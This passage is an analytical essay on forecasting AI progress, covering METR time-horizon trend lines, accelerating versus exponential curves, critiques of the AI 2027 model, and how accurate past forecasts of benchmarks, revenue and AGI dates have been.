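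In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is small and biased and the tasks are contrived. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error does more damage when it affects short and long tasks differently. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems and found one such difference. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

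That could explain part of the recent speed-up, since the record passed through the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. It can't explain all of it, because the horizon doubled every 113 days beyond that stretch, rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 that November.

Changing the tasks can change the trend even when the AI systems stay the same. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while an early GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Anyone who combines old and new estimates in one trend line will mistake part of the revision for progress. The safe way to link two versions is to compare only models that METR has run on both.

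### Curves that bend

Everything so far assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. Each could instead take 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more. Every row of the table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and has a first doubling time of 131 days.

| Each doubling takes | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) | Tasks of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | August 2027 | October 2029 | Never |
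| The same time | June 2027 | September 2028 | Never |
| 10% less than the last | April 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |

The three curves agree to within about five months on when AI can do month-long tasks, but they are 21 months apart for year-long tasks. The accelerating curve's doubling times (131, 118, 106 days and so on) add up to only 1,310 days, at the end of which the horizon becomes infinite. That date depends only on the choice of curve and the length of the first doubling, so it would be the same even if METR's latest measurement had put today's horizon at one second.

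The AI Futures Project gave such a curve much of the weight in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of AI taking over AI research. In a critique that year, titotal argued that past data gave the curve little support and that other curves that predicted very different futures fitted the same few points about as well. A graph the team had shared also didn't match the team's model.

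The modellers accepted that the graph was wrong. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should come more easily. An AI system that could do everything people can do would also have no finite time horizon, so growth must eventually outpace any exponential. This is a good reason to give the accelerating curve some probability, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins, which a forecast for 2028 needs.

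AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) shows how much the faulty graph mattered. By early 2026, METR's 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph. The central trajectory implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the three hours METR reported in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months.

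METR prefers a plain exponential because it fitted the points up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because the horizon has shown no sign of levelling off. That is a sensible reason not to fit a logistic curve, since tiny differences in data from before the bend produce very different estimates of the ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

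Test scores in percent have a ceiling, and a rising straight line will eventually cross it. If the best score on a benchmark was 60% last year and is 80% now, adding 20 points a year gives 100% next year and 120% the year after. A better method is to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer, which went from 1.5 (60/40) to 4 (80/20). Multiplying by the same factor again gives odds of 10.7, or a score of 91%, next year. If one question in twenty has a faulty answer key, the score will flatten near 95% whatever the trend.

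Small gains near the top of a benchmark's scale are also harder to achieve than their size suggests. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. That required cutting failures almost in half, from 28% to 15%. The actual best score was 74.5%.

### Past the end of the ruler

Converting scores to hours removes the 100% ceiling, but METR still can't measure a system well if it passes nearly all the tasks. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable. All the dates for week-long and month-long tasks in the tables above concern horizons beyond that limit. Two of the dates for week-long tasks had passed by November 2026, and METR's January suite couldn't have shown whether they were right.

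A reading above the 16-hour limit should go into a spreadsheet as "more than 16 hours". Recording it as exactly 16 would make growth look as if it had stopped, and using the fitted value would add noise to the next extrapolation.

Longer tasks are the obvious fix, but having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of expert work before any AI system has tried them. METR released a new task suite on 20 November 2026 alongside Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Growth remained exponential on some abilities, but AI systems did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found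 none of the designs useful.

That gap matters to the head of department because a programmer's week includes deciding what to build, which no program can mark as a pass or a fail. Companies have begun to publish data on real work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
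|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon hardly moves, from 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve became shallower, which in METR's formula means that they remained unreliable on short ones. The 80% figures are guesses, because each curve has only two points and the table has no tasks that short.

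In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times too high for these companies' real work. He concludes that the charts are wrong, but the error could be limited to untidy tasks. Researchers may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

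At a 50% success rate, week-long tasks at OpenAI are a little over four doublings away, which means mid-2028 if each doubling takes five months. At an 80% success rate, they are seven doublings away, which means the late 2030s if each takes 19 months. A date that rests on so small a change between two estimates isn't reliable. But as these figures show, a forecast that AI will do a week of programming by 2027 depends heavily on which success rate and kind of task the forecaster has in mind.

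### What has to keep growing

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. For example, growth in training compute may fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year once training runs stop getting longer. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 131 to 164 days, and the forecast date for month-long tasks would move from June to October 2027. The proportional link is an assumption, since better methods also lengthen horizons, but the calculation shows how far a slowdown in compute growth could push back the date.

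METR's fastest doubling time covers an unusual period. From late 2024, developers expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Spending on it could grow very quickly while it was still a small part of the budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January figures, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

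AI systems could also speed up the research that improves them, which would make the trend steeper. In November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's own capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

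Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes visible with the unreleased models, which only Anthropic and the people it gives access to can test.

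Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that the "intelligence explosion" would come in 2027 after all. The head of department can test the forecast without deciding whether he is right. A steady 131-day doubling time assumes that the forces slowing progress and those speeding it up roughly cancel out, so she can repeat the calculation with doublings that get faster or slower over time.

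### Adding indicators that can disagree

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying on time horizons alone. Its model predicts when an automated coder, an AI that can take over a leading company's coding, will arrive. The team had been guessing what time horizon such a system would have, and had come to doubt that any finite number was right. It now runs the model with three anchors (time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue), and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each one.

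The team favors the speed-up. Its simplest version assumes that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

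This indicator relies on uncertain estimates of the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported that their speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which are probably too low because enthusiasts were reluctant to take part. The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the starting estimate because it tracks the excess, which is the speed-up minus 1. Starting from 1.04, the excess needs almost nine doublings instead of four, which moves the date back two years to spring 2030.

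Revenue is easier to count. The team estimates that a leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But revenue can also rise because customers find new uses for the same model, or because a company moves chips from research to serving paying users. A forecast based on revenue also requires a guess about how much a company with an automated coder would earn.

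All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views. All three methods also feed into one model of how computing power turns into ability, and a collapse in AI investment would slow all three indicators together.

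A useful second indicator should be able to stall while the first keeps rising. OpenAI's record of real tasks qualifies, because messy work can hold it back even as scores on tidy benchmarks climb. Another would be a count of week-long jobs that a software firm gave to an AI system and accepted without repairs. If the horizon doubles twice more and such a count barely moves, the head of department will know that she has been extrapolating the wrong measure.

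### What a plain trend line does well

The trend line is still worth using despite these problems. Anyone can see its inputs, redo the calculation in a minute and identify exactly which number they dispute, which most expert judgments don't allow. It also helps keep a forecaster's own sense of what is plausible from biasing the forecast.

The LEAP experts forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which was too cautious even by the slowest trend. METR's May reading nearly reached it. Extrapolating from the 1.5 hours on record in April gives 3.7 hours at a doubling time of 197 days, 5.8 hours at 131 days and 11 hours at 89 days. The superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed gave 3.5 hours, also below the slowest trend. In January, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, adjusting upward from the long-run trend, which pointed to a little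 under 20. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and she decided that she had been much too conservative.

These forecasts were for less than a year ahead, where the trend line is most reliable. Six months after Opus 4.6, doubling times of 207 and 89 days give horizons of 22 and 50 hours, a difference no larger than the measurement error. By September 2028, when the college's course begins, they give 280 hours (under two months of work) and 18,000 hours (nine years).

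For the programmer's week, the head of department should therefore record a range of dates and the kind of task each date refers to. For tidy, METR-style tasks at 80% success, the range is May 2027 to December 2028. For real research work, mid-2028 is a reasonable estimate at 50% success, and there is no usable trend yet at 80%.

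## Checking how accurate past forecasts of AI progress were

The head of department now has several predicted dates for a machine that can do a week of a programmer's work, and she doesn't know how far to trust any of them. Nobody can score a forecast for 2028 yet, but many forecasts from 2021 onwards have come due, so she can look up how far off they were and in which direction.

### Forecasts of test scores

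In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best score at the time was about 7%. The central forecast was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated the MMLU score, predicting 57% when the result was 67.5%, and slightly overestimated the score on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering. The MATH result came from Minerva, a model that Google announced in the last days of June. If the question had closed a week earlier, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high.

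A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. Its organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that changed other people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. For four of these, all about AI, the institute compared the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to the actual outcomes.

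| What happened | Superforecasters had given it | Experts had given it |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The experts did clearly better on AI questions, but even they gave the outcomes that occurred only a 25% probability.

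LEAP, the institute's later panel, has made the same kind of error. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. METR's May estimate of the 80% time horizon nearly matched the experts' forecast for the end of 2026 and had already passed the public's forecast, which the Forecasting Research Institute put at 3 hours.

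The programming miss is smaller than "four years early" suggests. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) lists further misses. Todd, who was more bullish than most of his fellow members of the LEAP panel, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. OpenAI claimed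 to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. Todd chose these examples, so they are not a full scoring of the panel. In his judgment, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

One group came much closer on test scores. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 did. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the XPT participants. Epoch AI published the results. The last column below, calculated from them, gives the forecast change as a percentage of the actual change, so 100% is perfect and anything lower means forecasters expected too little change.

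| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
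| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

Many respondents reasoned that Cybench was hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. They also expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test.

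The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* observed that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among earlier respondents. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 about 30 points below the final result and the median after it about 10 points above. Pooling the two groups gave a forecast within one point of the result, but few people in either group had predicted that figure. The 24% starting score also came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI measured the final result, and Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

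### Forecasts of everything else

The head of department cares more about programmers' work than about test scores, so she also needs to know how accurately forecasters predicted events outside the laboratory.

The widest record comes from 111 Metaculus questions that the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with prize money and deadlines from six months to more than six years away. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, based on where each result fell on the crowd's cumulative distribution. If forecasters have no bias, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of that distribution.

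The 69 results together passed this test, but errors on different subjects had cancelled out. Benchmark results fell too often in the upper part of the curve, which means the crowd's forecasts were too low. Results for computing power and numbers of publications fell too often in the lower part, so those forecasts were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly too high, but by an amount that chance could explain. A source with no overall bias can therefore still be biased on the kind of question a reader cares about.

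When the crowd overestimated a result, it tended to do so by a wide margin. Results below the median forecast were more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution than between the bottom tenth and the median. But the computing questions were mostly about public supercomputers that run scientific simulations, some of them without the graphics chips that AI developers use, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of frontier training runs. The questions about paper counts covered periods of about six months, in which the timing of conferences can affect the count more than growth in the field does.

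The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents explained that they assumed revenue would double or triple each year. That was sensible, but the growth rate changed and revenue grew nearly fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

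They erred in the other direction on public concern, which they expected to more than quadruple. On whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were, they gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. (Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI, which decides the ratings, deleted a fourth category during the year.)

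The accuracy of other real-world forecasts also varied by subject. Todd reports that most LEAP panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. They and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Progress was mostly slower than the scenario in *AI 2027*. Todd notes that the scenario represented the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions by how quickly each measure moved compared with the scenario. For example, the scenario had a leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about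 $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

The project's overall figure of 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each subject and then averaging the subjects. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The project's team prefers the lower figure because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than ability. That is a reasonable choice, but the people who chose the weights also made the predictions. Todd, citing a later update from the project, puts the pace at 70 to 90%.

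### Whether Metaculus beats a coin toss

In 2023 a critic of Metaculus claimed that its record on yes/no questions about AI was "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset of its questions. It then scored all its resolved AI questions. In the table, lower scores are better, and "no knowledge" means answering 50% to every yes/no question and, for questions answered on a scale, treating every value as equally likely.

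| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 questions about dates and quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction, which weights people by their records | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On yes/no questions, the community's error was 17% lower than that of a forecaster with no knowledge, and on questions about dates and quantities it was 44% lower. Metaculus argues that the community's yes/no score of 0.207 can be good if the questions are hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p should expect a score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. In Metaculus's simulation, a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance.

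Metaculus is right that its forecasts contain information, particularly about dates and quantities, but always answering 50% is an easy rule to beat. Most yes/no questions about AI ask whether something new will happen by a deadline, and usually it doesn't. Of 41 such questions that had resolved by mid-2021, 11 resolved "yes". The community's forecasts from early in each question's life had a Brier score of 0.203 (lower is better). Answering 35% to every question would have scored the same, and answering 27% would have scored 0.196. Nobody knew in advance that 27% was the best flat answer, but any flat answer from 19% to 35% would have done at least as well as the community.

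The same test is worth running on any record of yes/no forecasts. It compares the source's Brier score with s(1 − s), where s is the share of questions whose answer was "yes". If the source's score is no lower, its forecasts distinguished too poorly between developments that happened and those that didn't to beat a forecast of s on every question.

### Crowds, individuals and two simple rules

The XPT offers the clearest comparison between individuals and an aggregate. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. If individual accuracy follows a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about five in six participants. Choosing experts over superforecasters mattered far less, since the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public were 1.82 standard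 deviations less accurate than the median participant.

A harder test is to compare the forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities that kept changing at the same rate.

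The no-change rule does badly on fast-moving AI measures. The last column of the AI Digest table shows this, since a percentage between 0 and 200 means the forecast was closer to the result than "no change" was. The median respondent beat the no-change rule on all five benchmarks and on revenue, and lost only on public concern. The rule is therefore easy to beat on AI benchmarks, and the comparison that matters is with the trend rule.

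The head of department can apply both rules to a forecast that will soon resolve. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The no-change forecast is $30.4 billion, the previous year's total for those two companies and xAI. Under the trend rule, another year of 4.8-fold growth would give about $146 billion. Actual revenue had reached $100 billion by July, so the no-change forecast was far too low. If the year ends above $118 billion, the midpoint between the superforecasters' forecast and the trend forecast, the trend rule will have been more accurate than the superforecasters.

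Anyone using a trend rule to check past forecasts has to choose the rule before seeing the result. Otherwise they will be tempted to pick the stretch of past data that best fits the result, and the rule will look more accurate than it could have been at the time. In early 2025, for example, AI revenue appeared to be doubling or tripling each year, and a rule based on that trend would have been far off.

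### How many separate surprises

Forecasters did poorly on four XPT questions about AI and on several from LEAP. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the errors had separate causes.

If the four XPT questions were independent, the probability of all four results would be the product of the individual probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. The results would then support the experts' view of AI 65 times more strongly. But all four results depended on rapid improvement in language models. If they were bound to happen together or not at all, their joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The experts' advantage would then be less than fourfold. The true ratio is somewhere between the two, probably nearer the lower one, so the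 four results are best counted as one or two surprises.

Having many forecasters doesn't help with this problem either. The AI Digest asked survey respondents for ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges did, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. The benchmark figure looks like excellent calibration, but it comes from five results, all from the same year. The 149 people who gave a range for RE-Bench were all forecasting the same number, so a single stronger or weaker model could have made most of them right or wrong together.

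Scoring forecasts before their target dates also makes forecasters seem to underestimate progress more than they do. If a forecast is that AI will reach some score in 2030, it can be proved too slow as soon as a system passes that score, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. Anyone who collects the forecasts of this kind that have already failed by 2026 will find almost nothing but underestimates, even if forecasters have no bias.

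Looking only at questions that have resolved can misleadingly suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. By mid-2021, seven of Metaculus's 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. But forecasters had, if anything, expected too much progress. The crowd had given five of the date questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two of those had. On the yes/no questions from the same period, the middle forecast implied that 17 of 41 developments would happen, and 11 did.

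This bias affects most of Todd's examples, because they concern forecasts for the end of 2026 or later. It doesn't affect the XPT's benchmark questions or the AI Digest survey, which had fixed dates that have passed. AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project. The new survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, asks about benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up programmers, and public opinion. Its questions resolve at the end of December and will provide a second year of results that weren't selected for being early.

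### Whether to correct for past underestimation

If forecasters have usually been too slow, the head of department has a serious case for moving their dates earlier. Steinhardt's forecasters, the Metaculus crowd, the XPT participants and the LEAP panel all underestimated benchmark scores, over five years and under different incentives. Todd also identifies two habits behind his own errors that other people probably share. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent faster progress would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also thought of scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both habits lead to forecasts that are too low during rapid growth.

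Adjusting new forecasts for past errors may overcorrect them, because forecasters learn and may have already made the adjustment themselves. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. The AI Digest respondents went from far too low on FrontierMath to somewhat too high within weeks of o3's release. The errors also vary by subject, even within technology. The XPT participants underestimated AI progress but greatly overestimated progress in clean energy. The superforecasters' median for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

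The Metaculus Prediction was in effect a standing correction to the Metaculus community's forecasts. It made them more confident, because crowds are too cautious on most subjects. This may have helped on yes/no questions about AI, where it scored 0.182 against the community's 0.207 (lower is better). On questions about dates and quantities, it scored slightly worse than the uncorrected community forecast. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had already been overconfident on the date and quantity questions about AI where it did worst, and the correction increased that overconfidence.

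The size of a correction is also hard to estimate. One way is to convert the forecast score and the actual score into odds of a correct answer and compare them. For Cybench, the forecast of 62% gives odds of 62/38 = 1.63, and the result of 82% gives 82/18 = 4.56, so the forecast odds needed to be multiplied by 2.8 to match the result.

| Benchmark | Odds in the forecast | Odds in the result | Correction that would have been right |
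|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 1.63 | 4.56 | × 2.8 |
| OSWorld | 1.50 | 2.65 | × 1.8 |
| FrontierMath | 0.67 | 0.69 | × 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.33 | 4.24 | × 0.58 |

The geometric mean of the four corrections to the odds is 1.3, which would raise a forecast score of 50% to 57%. With so few benchmarks, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.9, so the right correction could more than halve the odds or nearly quadruple them. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the four results as independent.

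The standard remedy for such a noisy estimate is to shrink it towards no correction. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is 0.27, with a standard error of 0.34. Suppose the head of department believed beforehand that a group's bias is typically about 0.3 in either direction. The evidence then gets a weight of 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.34²) = 44%, which reduces the estimate to 0.12 and the multiplier to about 1.13. A forecast score of 50% becomes 53%, a change too small to base the decision about the course on.

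Correcting a forecast with newer data usually works better than applying a multiplier. For example, LEAP's median expert expected AI systems to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030, but METR's measurement during that survey was already 3.1 hours. Even at METR's slow rate of 197 days per doubling, the 1.4 doublings from 3.1 to eight hours would take about nine months, which moves the date about three years earlier, to early 2027. A forecaster can record the panel's 2030 date unchanged and list the 2027 date beside it as a separate, trend-based entry.

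Her range for week-long tasks, May 2027 to December 2028, needs no correction for the panels' caution, because it comes from METR's trend lines and the records of underestimation are about people's judgment. The XPT's trend rule did at least as well as the crowd without any adjustment. If she later adds a panel's probability for a test score or a time horizon, she can keep the published number, calculate a corrected version, and check whether the two would lead to different decisions. She should not correct a panel's forecast of how programmers' jobs will change, since the records on real-world effects are inconsistent even on the direction of the error.

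## Judging predictions of dates that have not arrived

All of these corrections come from forecasts whose outcomes are known. The head of department's list also includes several dates for AGI, from 2030 to 2050, none of which can be scored yet. She can still check how earlier predictions of this kind turned out, whether the forecasters revise their dates as well-informed people would, and whether their answers contradict each other.

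### Seventy years of predicted dates

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018 and lists 19 surveys, the first from 1972. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions, reducing each to a single year and taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

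Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts had no visible advantage, and that recent predictions may well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones.

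The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were apparently the predictions labelled "expert authority", a label for predictions based on expert intuition, the predictor's own or someone else's, without further reasons. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

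Armstrong then repeated the analysis, grouping the predictors by what they worked on. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
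| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups differ, although 54% of the AGI researchers is only about seven people. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers two explanations. Either some groups know more than others, or people who already expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The predicted dates alone can't show which explanation is right.

Surveys also gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* guessed in 2015 that this effect made published dates less than a decade too early, and that optimists' greater tendency to work in AI made them about two decades too early. These guesses don't justify adding twenty years to a forecast for 2027, since they concerned dates that were mostly decades away. But they are a reason to trust Anthropic's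 announcement less than a survey of people who weren't making public predictions.

People don't tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, though this is a popular suspicion. Of 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' version of the data, age and predicted waiting time are almost uncorrelated.

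The 15 failures are weaker evidence than they look. Only predictions that named a year now past have come due, and all of them were wrong because AGI has not arrived. They would be wrong even if most predictions for later years turned out to be right.

It would be more damaging if people had kept making the same prediction whatever happened in the field. Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which AI Impacts considers weak evidence that new information hardly affects them. The evidence is weak partly because most of the predictions were made within the same twenty years. The six from before 1980 were more optimistic. All of them put AI fewer years away than the overall median of 30, which would happen by chance 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that a larger early survey was not unusually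 optimistic.

Armstrong and Sotala's other argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts judge best when they repeat the same task and quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict AGI can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. People are fairly good at estimating how long a large amount of known work will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts that extend a trend in compute or time horizons treat AGI as grind. The head of department should check whether the forecasters argue that no new insight is needed or only assume it.

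### Why good forecasters can't predict their own revisions

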